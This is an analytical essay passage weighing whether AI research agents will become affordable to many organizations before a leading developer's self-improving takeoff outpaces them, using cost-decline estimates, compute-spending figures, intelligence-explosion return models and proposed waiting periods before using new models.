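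Research also needs experiments. OpenAI used most of its computing in 2024 for experiments, not for final training runs or serving customers, according to media reports summarized by Epoch AI. Users of GPT-4 and o1 had no such expense. An attack on a browser takes some trial and error, but the attacker knows within hours whether it works, whereas testing a new training method may take weeks on thousands of chips.

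A hacker may need only one success, while a research fleet needs many agents working at once. A 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up half the memory of an RTX 5090. The other half could hold the histories of two agents if they were as compact as Kimi K2.6's, at about 7 GB each. The fleet needs room for 2,600 agents at busy times, so it would need 1,300 cards, which cost about $3.3 million. Many companies could afford that, but a hobbyist could not. Agents on a model that small would also be much weaker than the ones OpenAI's researchers used in October.

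## What the leading firms can run in the meantime

If the price of the example fleet falls 5-fold a year, then in 1.6 years about 500 companies will be able to pay for it with a tenth of their research budgets. They will get agents as good as the ones OpenAI's researchers had in October 2026. OpenAI will probably have much better agents by then, because cheaper inference helps leading firms too and they have far more money to spend on it.

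### Why the best model costs more every year

On the benchmarks that Gundlach and colleagues studied, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high reasoning setting on ARC-AGI, a separate benchmark of visual puzzles.

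Both trends can hold because each new record tends to need more inference than the last. If inference gets 10 times cheaper but the next record takes 100 times as much of it, that record costs 10 times as much as the last one did. In the table below, which uses invented prices, each level gets 5 times cheaper every year, and each new record costs 5 times as much as the previous one did when it was new.

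| Level | Cost per task now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's record | $1 | $0.20 | $0.04 |
| Next year's record | not available | $5 | $1 |
| The record in two years | not available | not available | $25 |

The price of the best model rises from $1 to $25 per task over two years, even though each level of capability gets cheaper. A buyer who can pay only $1 per task can use the best model today, but in two years will have to use one that is a year old.

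More generally, suppose the cost of the record rises by a factor of *g* a year. A record set *s* years from now will cost *g*^*s* times as much as today's when it is new, and by year *t* its price will have fallen by a factor of *d*^(*t* − *s*). A buyer whose budget just covers today's record can afford the new one once these two factors are equal, which puts the buyer behind the frontier by

*t* − *s* = *t* × ln *g* / (ln *g* + ln *d*)

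At *d* = 5, the buyer falls about 5 months further behind each year if *g* is 3, and nearly 8 months if *g* is 18.

The range for *g* is rough because the data include only seven models that set a record on GPQA Diamond. Higher spending mattered much more on some benchmarks than on others. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the benchmark constant. On SWE-bench Verified and the AIME questions, the records improved 12% and 14% faster than the cost-adjusted scores. A buyer with a limited budget could therefore keep up fairly well in coding and mathematics. That is encouraging for outsiders who want research agents, although these tasks are much shorter than real research.

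### Ord and Denain on the cost of reasoning

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that high running costs will persist. His argument concerns reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries many problems and the developer's software rewards it for correct answers. RL can make a model better at using a given number of tokens, and can also teach it to make good use of many more. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but the extra tokens cost money every time the model uses them. A $1 billion training run adds 10 cents to the cost of each answer if the model gives 10 billion answers, and 1 cent if it gives 100 billion, but a dollar's worth of reasoning adds a dollar to every answer that needs it.

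*Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, 2025) compares the size of the two effects using Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and an earlier model that Ord assumed was its starting point. On a set of hard mathematics problems, RL added 6 percentage points at the same number of tokens. Reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, or 82% of the total gain. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond and 92% on the AIME questions, though Ord thinks the last figure is partly due to fitting a straight line to scores that can't go below zero.

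More RL could replace some of the longer reasoning, but Ord expects this to be very expensive. In OpenAI's charts for o1, using 100 times as much inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic scale that is half the slope, so matching the gain from 100 times the inference would take 10,000 times the RL. Developers could afford huge increases in RL while it was a tiny part of their training costs. Once RL costs as much as the rest of training, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. Ord concludes that most further gains from this kind of training will have to come from longer reasoning.

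Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the burden is temporary, because the cost of any given level of ability soon falls. Suppose it costs $50,000 to reproduce the web interface of a complicated economic model with the first AI that can do it. Two years later, the same job would cost $500 if the price fell 10-fold a year, or $2,000 if it fell 5-fold a year, the slower end of Denain's range. Denain points out that Ord's analysis of agent costs included only models that were among the best available when they came out, so it could not show how much the cost of the same ability later fell.

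Denain also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of its charts, and Ord had to read the slopes from a handful of points. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it cost so little. In a later study by other researchers, an improved RL method had more than twice the slope of a standard one, though at a much smaller scale than o1's training.

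Denain and Ord mostly agree on costs. Denain accepts that new abilities often require long and expensive reasoning at first, and Ord's calculations do not rule out a later fall in price. Data from Gundlach and colleagues support both, since the cost of achieving the record score rose while the cost of reaching each fixed score fell. Ord's finding about longer reasoning is convincing for Sonnet 3.7 on those three benchmarks, provided the guess about the starting model is right. But outsiders can't settle how much more RL would help, because developers keep most of the relevant data private. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that RL may be why coding and mathematics scores improved with so little extra spending per answer, which fits Denain's view better than Ord's.

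It is also unclear whether the best agents are getting more expensive compared with people. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), used a METR chart to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work they replace. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour on the tasks where it was most economical and $350 on the longest tasks it could manage, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older and weaker model, cost as little as 40 cents an hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence of rising hourly costs and warns that the OpenAI prices seem to be only METR's estimates.

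The $350 is probably too high for another reason. It is the budget that o3 needed for a 1.5-hour time horizon, divided by 1.5 hours. But a model's time horizon depends partly on whether it succeeds at longer tasks, so the budget has to cover those too, and a typical 1.5-hour task would use only part of it.

Ord's argument implies that the leaders keep an advantage over outsiders even after an equally good model's weights become public, because outsiders still have to pay for the reasoning. Denain's reply implies that this advantage is temporary. If an ability takes 30 times as much inference as an outsider can afford, the outsider must wait 2.1 years at *d* = 5 and 1.3 years at *d* = 13.

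### A leader with 100 times the budget

In Pilz and colleagues' model, large investors in computing reach each new capability first, followed by companies with moderate budgets and then by individuals and small research groups. By then the large investors have moved on to something better.

The gap in performance need not shrink in the process. Suppose performance rises with the logarithm of effective computing power, which is money multiplied by efficiency. If an outsider has *x* and a leader has 100*x*, the difference between them is

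ln(100*x*) − ln(*x*) = ln 100 = 4.6

and it remains 4.6 however much efficiency multiplies *x*.

Pilz and colleagues assume at first that everyone trains their own models. An outsider who rents or downloads a model avoids most of that expense, so the following example includes only the cost of running agents. The outsider spends $60 million a year and the leader $6 billion. The price falls 5-fold a year for both, and the last column shows what happens if the leader also quadruples its budget every year.

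| Time | Price of one fleet | Outsider's fleets | Leader's fleets, fixed budget | Leader's fleets, budget growing 4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $600 million | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| After 1 year | $120 million | 0.5 | 50 | 200 |
| After 17 months | $60 million | 1 | 100 | 730 |
| After 2 years | $24 million | 2.5 | 250 | 4,000 |

The outsider can afford a full fleet after 17 months, whatever the leader does. If both budgets stay fixed, the leader can run 100 times as many agents as the outsider throughout. If the leader's budget quadruples every year while the outsider's stays fixed, the leader can run 1,600 times as many after two years.

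With fixed budgets, the outsider needs 2.9 years at *d* = 5, or 1.8 years at *d* = 13, to reach the 10 fleets that the leader can run today. A faster price decline therefore shortens the outsider's lag without changing the ratio. If the leader's budget grows 4-fold a year, the lag grows by about 10 months every year at *d* = 5 and by 6 or 7 months at *d* = 13.

No company has enough staff to supervise 4,000 fleets of today's agents. A leader with that much money would probably run fewer and better agents, or let them work with much less supervision. Having 100 times as many agents also doesn't make research 100 times as fast. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45, counting only the computing used for research. By that formula, 100 times the labor with the same amount of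 computing makes progress about 13 times as fast. To go 100 times as fast, the leader would need 100 times as much of both, which it may well have.

### How fast the leaders' spending is growing

The 4-fold growth in the example is Anthropic's recent rate. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that OpenAI's spending has been growing 3-fold a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI started from a higher level and has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

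At list prices, $40 billion would pay for 67 example fleets. That sum is about 90 times the entire research budget of the 500th company in the earlier count, so a 100-fold gap is realistic. Only part of the money goes to research, since Anthropic also has to serve its customers. In 2025 it spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on inference, according to media reports compiled by Epoch AI. If that split still held, about $24 billion a year would go to research and training.

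Some of the increase has gone into higher prices. Anthropic spent about $5 billion in the third quarter on chips rented on short contracts, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). In the filing, Anthropic describes these chips as significantly more expensive than comparable ones on multi-year contracts. It is now replacing them with cheaper long-term capacity, and its commitments total about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. An outsider that wants chips for a year or two can't easily get the same terms.

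The leading firms can't outgrow everyone else for very long. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the computing power of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If their capacity grows 4-fold a year and the world's grows 3-fold, a 20% share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they could keep quadrupling their capacity only if the world's spending on AI chips and data centers, already approaching $1 trillion a year, more than doubled every year. However, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to stop the growth in the near future.

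After 2.5 years of this growth, the world's total computing power would be almost 16 times as large as today. The share held by everyone except the two leaders would fall from 80% to 60%, but they would still have about 12 times as much computing power as they have now.

Outsiders are also spending more. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 12-fold in a year, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion. Its net revenue retention is about 900%, meaning existing customers were paying roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Their spending grew faster than Anthropic's spending on chips, but it started from a low level and can't keep growing this fast once AI takes up a large part of their budgets. The payments also help Anthropic buy more chips.

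According to the filing, about 250 customers paid Anthropic more than $10 million over the previous year for agents and other uses of Claude, more than 1,900 paid at least $1 million, and more than 11,900 paid at least $100,000. Lowering the spending threshold tenfold thus multiplies the number of customers by 6 or 8, which gives a budget exponent of 0.8 to 0.9. This is a check on the values of 0.7 and 1 used earlier, because it is based on what companies spend on AI instead of on their research budgets. Extending the pattern upward suggests that perhaps 50 customers already pay Anthropic at least $60 million a year, the amount the outsider in the example spends.

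These customers mostly seem to want better models rather than smaller bills. According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by only about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is roughly 3% of what customers would otherwise have paid. If they had all kept buying the same work while its price fell 5-fold a year, their bills would have dropped by a third in one quarter.

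### When it matters who is ahead

For many dangerous uses, the leaders' progress makes little difference. A criminal who wants to break into an unpatched computer needs only an agent good enough for that computer, even if OpenAI has a better one. For these uses, the number of organizations that can afford such an agent is the right thing to count.

The leaders' advantage does matter if they use it for defense. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use their better models to find security flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. This works only if people install the fixes. The same approach may not work at all in biology, where even a much better model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped to design.

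An organization can also start its own research loop, in which its agents help build better agents, without matching anyone else. It needs agents that can do most of the research and enough chips for their experiments. Until then, only the leaders can run such a loop. Pilz and colleagues expect this kind of temporary monopoly whenever a small increase in performance unlocks a new capability. In the 100-fold example, the monopoly would last 17 months if the necessary agents cost as much as the example fleet and the outsider could get them from the start.

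The ratio matters more in a race. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a slightly faster trader can take most of the profit. A company trying to build the best AI, or a government seeking military superiority, is in a similar position. Cheaper inference doesn't improve an outsider's chances in such a race if its rival gets the same discount. The outsider has to raise its budget faster than the leader does, or get savings the leader doesn't, for instance by distilling the leader's model.

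Followers can copy leaders, so a 100-fold gap in spending can lead to a much smaller gap in ability. Most developers of open-weight models have far fewer chips than OpenAI or Anthropic, yet their models lag by only about four months on average.

A rival may not need to win the race to avoid being dominated. If one fleet were enough to defend a country's computer networks against any attacker, the outsider in the example would be safe after 17 months. If the defender needed 1% as many agents as the attacker, the outsider would be safe only while the leader's budget stayed fixed. After two years of 4-fold growth in the leader's budget, the outsider would have 0.06% as many agents as the leader.

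## Comparing the spread with the speed of a takeoff

Better software makes research agents cheaper for outsiders, but it also gives the leading firms more agents on the same chips. If a new method halves the chip time an agent needs, an outsider's bill falls by half, and a leader that keeps all its chips running gets twice as many automated researchers. A faster price decline may therefore speed up takeoff as well as the spread of research agents to more organizations.

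Only part of the price decline works this way. Falling profit margins help customers but not the developer, which already pays only the cost. Cheaper chips help everyone who buys them, but a software intelligence explosion by definition happens with a fixed stock of chips. Software efficiency is the part that outsiders and leaders share, and the low value of *d*, 3.2, is an estimate of it.

Google DeepMind's paper *From AGI to ASI* shows how much this could matter to a leader. According to Xinzhiyuan's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), the paper describes 1,000 human-level AI instances multiplying tenfold every year, reaching 100 million after five years. It argues that so many instances, sharing knowledge and thinking much faster than people, would amount to superintelligence even if no single instance became smarter than a human. Tenfold growth is plausible, because if software efficiency improves 3.2-fold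 a year and the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.4-fold, the number of agents it can run grows 11-fold.

### When self-improvement would sustain itself

Older models of an intelligence explosion treat research as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Karthik Tadepalli objects in the GovAI paper that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, which is how much work a chip does on those tasks.

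An intelligence explosion requires AI to improve in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks more cheaply, but the research still has to wait for people to finish the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the number of automated researchers doesn't grow.

Both also have to improve fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. AI researchers have already used some of the easiest ones, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Tadepalli calculates a "return" for each kind of progress. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Progress accelerates if this return is above 1, because each doubling of research then more than doubles efficiency, and slows down if it is below 1. The capability return is calculated the same way, but for the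 maximum amount of research that could be done if AI labor were unlimited and only the tasks left to people held it back.

Growth rates from recent years give the two returns:

efficiency return = *g*ₑ / *g*ᵣ

capability return = *k* × *s* × *g*ₕ / ((1 − *σ*) × *g*ᵣ)

The growth rates are in natural logarithms, so 0.69 means doubling every year. Efficiency has grown at *g*ₑ = 0.92, or 2.5-fold a year, and research staff at *g*ᵣ = 0.86, or 2.4-fold. The efficiency return is the ratio of the two rates, 1.07. Each doubling of research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the 2-fold gain needed to sustain the next doubling.

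The capability return takes more steps to estimate because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which have grown at *g*ₕ = 1.93, doubling every 131 days. About 46% of that growth (*s*) came from software and the rest from more computing. The parameter *k* describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. At its baseline of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli sets *σ*, which measures how easily one research task can substitute for another, at 0.61. These values give a capability return of 3.45, far above the threshold.

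The inputs are very uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the simulations. Only the return for capability was above 1 in 37%, only the return for efficiency in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%.

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence. It is not a forecast, and different ranges would give a different share. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. Knowing its growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

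So anyone who expects research agents to spread quickly because software is getting more efficient should also expect a higher chance of an explosion. The low value of *d* gives an efficiency return of 1.36 by itself. Tadepalli's 1.07 is lower because it pools that estimate with three others from training rather than inference. If better chips account for 1.4-fold of the decline each year, a *d* of 5 implies a return of about 1.5, and a *d* of 13 implies 2.6. The 2.6 is slightly above Tadepalli's 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. It is probably too high, since part of the 13-fold decline comes from sellers losing the premium they charge for a new capability.

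### How strong an explosion would be

With a return just above 1, progress would accelerate very gradually. In Tadepalli's model, 1% more cumulative research eventually changes the speed of progress by *r* − 1 percent, where *r* is the lower of the two returns. Doubling cumulative research therefore multiplies the speed by 2^(*r* − 1), an increase of only 5% if *r* is 1.07.

Other researchers have published higher estimates. Eth and Davidson's 2025 paper on automating AI research gives a range of 1 to 4. Davidson and Houlden (2025) use computer vision data in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and settle on 1.2. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate 1.89 for language models. Tadepalli lists all three for comparison.

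| Estimate | Central return | Range | Speed multiplier when cumulative research doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 1.05 (0.7 to 2.9) |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.15 (0.7 to 6.1) |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 1.9 (1.05 to 4.6) |
| Eth and Davidson | none | 1 to 4 | 1 to 8 |

The estimates measure slightly different things. Eth and Davidson, like Davidson and Houlden, assume that AI already does all the research, and they use the efficiency of training. Tadepalli is mainly interested in the efficiency of inference, because that determines how many automated researchers a company can run. In Tadepalli's model people always keep some tasks, so it is poorly suited to predicting what happens after full automation. Still, the ranges overlap so much that the choice between them matters less than how wide each one is. At the low end of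 most ranges there is no explosion, and at the high end progress becomes several times faster with each doubling of research.

### What happens if experiments are the bottleneck

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing needed for experiments. The formula from Tadepalli's work on Anthropic can roughly correct for this. It treats research progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45.

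Suppose a company's research computing triples every year, a growth rate of 1.10, while its staff grows at 0.86. Its research input then grows at 0.55 × 0.86 + 0.45 × 1.10 = 0.97. Software efficiency grows at 0.92, so the efficiency return is 0.92 / 0.97 = 0.95. But in a software explosion the chips stay fixed and only the labor part of the formula grows, which lowers the return to 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52. An explosion requires a return of 1, about twice as high. To reach that, software efficiency would have to improve 5.8-fold a year.

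This may be too pessimistic, because better algorithms can also make experiments cheaper. If they did so as quickly as they make agents cheaper, both parts of the formula would grow and the return would be back at 0.95, close to the threshold. AI with better judgment about which experiments to run would help too. Tadepalli's model includes little of this effect, although such "research taste" is prominent in other forecasts. Whether a takeoff sustains itself could therefore depend on how much researchers can learn from small, cheap experiments, which no public data establish.

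### What a few months' delay costs an outsider

Even if outsiders always follow the leaders by the same number of months, the gap in what they can do may grow. Let *x*(*t*) be the natural logarithm of the leaders' software efficiency at time *t*, and suppose outsiders get each improvement *τ* years later. The gap is then

*x*(*t*) − *x*(*t* − *τ*)

If efficiency grows at a constant rate *g*, the gap stays at *gτ*. With *g* = 1.2 (3.3-fold growth a year) and a delay of *τ* = 0.3 years, the leaders are e^0.36 ≈ 1.4 times as efficient.

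In a takeoff, growth speeds up as AI improves. A simple way to represent this is to let the growth rate rise with efficiency, so that *g* = *g*₀e^(*κx*). The parameter *κ* sets the strength of the feedback. At *κ* = 0.3, each doubling of efficiency makes further progress 23% faster. Since *g* is the rate at which *x* changes, integrating gives

*x*(*t*) = −(1/*κ*) ln(1 − *κg*₀*t*)

and a growth rate of *g*₀/(1 − *κg*₀*t*). Subtracting the outsiders' efficiency from the leaders' gives the gap:

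(1/*κ*) ln[(1 − *κg*₀(*t* − *τ*)) / (1 − *κg*₀*t*)]

The table shows how many times as efficient the leaders are, using *g*₀ = 1.2 and *κ* = 0.3. These values are illustrative, not estimates of what will happen.

| Time | Steady growth, 0.3-year delay | Accelerating, 0.3-year delay | Accelerating, 9-month delay | Accelerating, 15-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
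| After 1 year | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| After 2 years | 1.4 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 24 |
| After 2.5 years | 1.4 | 11 to 12 | 78 | 290 |

If outsiders stay 0.3 years behind, or just under four months, the leaders' advantage still grows from 1.4-fold to more than 11-fold. Outsiders can therefore lose ground even when the open-weight lag holds steady in months. Any lead in chips multiplies the leaders' advantage further. The effect on research speed is smaller. With an exponent of 0.55 on labor and equal computing for experiments, 11.5 times as many researchers make progress about 3.8 times as fast.

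The result is very sensitive to *κ*. If efficiency is the bottleneck and parallel researchers don't duplicate each other's work, Tadepalli's model implies *κ* = 1 − 1/*r*, where *r* is the return. A *κ* of 0.3 then requires a return of 1.43, which roughly a quarter of the simulations reach if the efficiency returns follow a lognormal distribution. At the central return of 1.07, *κ* is 0.065. After two and a half years, the leaders are then less than 1.6 times as efficient as outsiders with a 0.3-year delay.

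The formula also becomes unrealistic near the end, since with these values efficiency becomes infinite after 2.8 years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that growth of this kind is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the "generation time", the time to go once around the feedback loop, must shrink rapidly toward zero. After two years in the example, efficiency doubles every two months, which a company might manage. After two and a half years, it doubles every three weeks. If a company still needs a month or more to train, test and start using a better model, both growth and the gap will already be smaller than the formula predicts.

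### The case that takeoff finishes first

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has done the most to describe a takeoff in which one developer outpaces everyone else. In its scenario *AI 2027*, the front-runner is up to nine months ahead of its rivals and uses its best systems internally. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 saying that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The argument doesn't depend on the year, because a nine-month lead would be just as useful in 2030.

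Secrecy makes a lead like this harder to close because outsiders can't distill a model they can't use. If a leader stopped selling its best models, the measured open-weight lag could also look short while the real lag grew. In the accelerating example, an outsider that fell from nine months behind to 15 would have a 24-fold disadvantage after two years instead of a 9.5-fold one.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects AI to improve itself to superintelligence by 2030. Patel has also argued for the past year and a half that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. The forecast assumes that AI will overcome this limitation, so current AI's failures at ordinary jobs don't refute the forecast.

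Some evidence suggests that the acceleration has begun. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been "advancing drastically fast" since roughly the summer. OpenAI's success rates on research tasks rose steeply during the year, as did the share of Anthropic's research that Claude led, which reached 26%. Kinniment and colleagues at METR also found rapid improvement in publicly available models, so not all the evidence comes from companies describing their own products.

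Most of these figures don't measure the speedup of the whole research process. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup at Anthropic comes closer, but it covers only one company. For a takeoff to outpace the spread of research agents to more organizations, the feedback also has to keep getting stronger after the easiest tasks are automated.

### The case that research agents spread first

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), a safety report on DeepMind's new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in DeepMind's own work. It also found that AI was automating some components of research but that humans remained involved. This is useful evidence because it concerns the whole research process at a leading company, where any feedback loop ought to show up early.

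A few weeks later, DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that the company's models were improving themselves, according to Morris (2026), in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*. His claim is compatible with the October finding if AI now contributes to each new model without yet shortening the whole process very much. DeepMind may also have chosen a different emphasis for each statement because a safety report and a press interview have different audiences. The October finding deserves more weight because it came from a formal assessment, but the November interview suggests that it may already be going out of date.

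Progress on public tests looks steady too. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. The score rose at 14.8 points a year from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If AI agents were making AI research much faster, the index had not started rising faster as a result by then.

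Research ability could be accelerating even if this index rises in a straight line, because nobody knows how many points a given increase in ability adds. The data also cover only released models, most of which came out before the summer that worried Amodei. The index has sped up before. Models without long reasoning had been improving by only 6 points a year, and one new training method more than doubled that pace.

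Naam gives a more direct reason for doubt, calculating in his September article that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but not a runaway. He argues that training, reasoning time and numbers of agents all have diminishing returns, so a company has to put in more and more to keep up the same pace. He cites Anthropic's report that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current rate of progress, which is a much weaker result than accelerating it.

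Naam's figure implies a feedback loop at 10% to 20% of the strength it needs, whereas Tadepalli's central estimate puts efficiency just above the threshold. Much of the gap may exist because they measure different stages. Naam starts from the feedback in current data, while people still do much of the work. Tadepalli calculates what the feedback would become as AI took over nearly all the tasks. A loop that is weak at 26% automation could be strong at 99%. Naam replies that even fully autonomous AI researchers would face the same diminishing returns, but he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that better data could change his conclusion.

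The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automation will ever get that far by taking over tasks one at a time. He points out that Anthropic's chart of its research automation still shows 0% at the highest level. Once a company understands a piece of work well enough to specify it, AI can do it, but people still have to do the connecting work that is hard to specify. Similarly, many software companies reached the point where AI wrote nearly all their code, but they shipped software only moderately faster.

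If Narayanan is right, Tadepalli's capability return is too high. Tadepalli assumes that longer time horizons will keep automating the same fraction of the remaining work, but connecting work may not become easier to automate when AI can handle longer tasks. Human labor would then limit every company's research, however cheap its agents were. The leaders' extra agents would be worth less, which would give outsiders more time.

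Outsiders also may not have to catch up with a single dominant company. In October, Stewart reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score on Epoch AI's index, with DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. With three companies so close, one is less likely to pull far ahead of the other two, though all three could still leave everyone else behind.

### Waiting before using a new model

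Leaders could also slow down on purpose. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, proposes a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for their own AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The company has also postponed training its next model from November to January, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

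The longest of these waits is close to the most recent open-weight lag, which was 93 days in early December. If a company released a model on the day it finished training but kept its own researchers from using it for 90 days, an equally capable open-weight model would arrive three days after the researchers could start. For that one level of capability, the wait would remove nearly all of the company's head start.

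The effect of a 90-day wait on a company's head start depends on the release date. If a company usually uses a model privately for three months before release, and an open-weight model takes another three months to match it, the company's researchers have a six-month head start. A 90-day wait cuts this to three months if the release date stays the same. If the company also postpones the release by 90 days, the open-weight match will probably be delayed equally, leaving the head start at six months. A rule meant to help outsiders catch up would therefore have to cover the release date too, whereas Amodei's proposal is meant to control the speed of self-improvement.

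An equal number of days also doesn't make companies equal competitors, because the company keeps using its previous model while it waits. Models improve by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a model from 90 days earlier is about 3.5 points weaker. That is the difference between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out 84 days apart. Researchers limited to the older model would be slower but could still get a lot done.

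Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 60-day wait before each new model delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. They conclude that these delays fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

During those 126 days, the price of the example fleet would fall another 1.7-fold at *d* = 5 and 2.4-fold at *d* = 13. With *α* at 1, the number of organizations able to pay for it would grow by the same factors. But only outsiders that already had access to good enough models and chips would benefit, and only if software efficiency kept improving at the same rate.

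A simple sum gives a similar answer for Anthropic's shorter wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström supposes that self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, even if research stops completely during each one. Häggström considers the commitment hopelessly inadequate. It is probably more useful for testing how to run and enforce such a rule than for slowing development.

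Waiting periods could matter more in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. An explosion can approach infinite speed only if the time between generations shrinks toward zero, which a mandatory 60-day wait would prevent. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei comparing the wait to "a control rod" in a reactor. In the accelerating example, efficiency is doubling every two months after two years. If each new model brought one doubling, a 60-day wait would start to limit growth around then.

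Tadepalli suggests limiting efficiency progress directly, since an explosion can't happen in the model without it. At the central estimate, lowering the efficiency return by about 6% would prevent the explosion. This would barely affect the spread. A *d* of 5 would drop to about 4.7, and the 500th company would wait about three weeks longer. But the central estimate could easily be wrong. If the true return were 2.5, a regulator would have to remove 60% of efficiency growth, and outsiders would then lose much of the price decline that was supposed to let them catch up.

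The AI Futures Project thinks all these measures are too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. The short lag that gives outsiders hope of catching up also means a single country can't slow down for long by itself.

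### Which finishes first

Since nobody knows *T*, the time until followers can no longer catch up, the table at the end uses four values, from six months to five years. It assumes that such agents initially cost as much as the example fleet, that companies spend a tenth of their research budgets on them, and that outsiders get access after nine months.

The experiment rows use the same allowances as before, which start at $100 million and $600 million a year. At *d* = 5, the 500th company can afford the agents and the small allowance after 2.8 years. With the large allowance it waits 7.7 years, almost all of it for experiments to become cheaper.

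Some combinations in the table are more likely than others because the same causes affect both the spread and the takeoff. If *d* is 13 because software is improving very quickly, a takeoff of six months or a year becomes more plausible, so outsiders can't count on having both the fastest price decline and five years to use it. If useful research requires the large allowance for experiments, the leaders' own takeoff is likely to be slow, because their experiments also need chips and time. But the leaders start with far more chips, so a shortage of experiments would hold back outsiders more.

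The outcome also depends on how many organizations are needed to stop one firm from dominating. If the 36 companies that can already pay are enough, research agents spread in time as long as takeoff lasts more than nine months, or 15 months with the slowest access. If 500 are needed, the price also has to fall before that many can pay.

| What outsiders need | Time needed | First if *T* is 6 months | First if *T* is 1 year | First if *T* is 2 years | First if *T* is 5 years |
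|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access only, 36 companies | 9 months | Takeoff | Spread | Spread | Spread |
| Agents for 500 companies, *d* = 13 | 1.0 year | Takeoff | About even | Spread | Spread |
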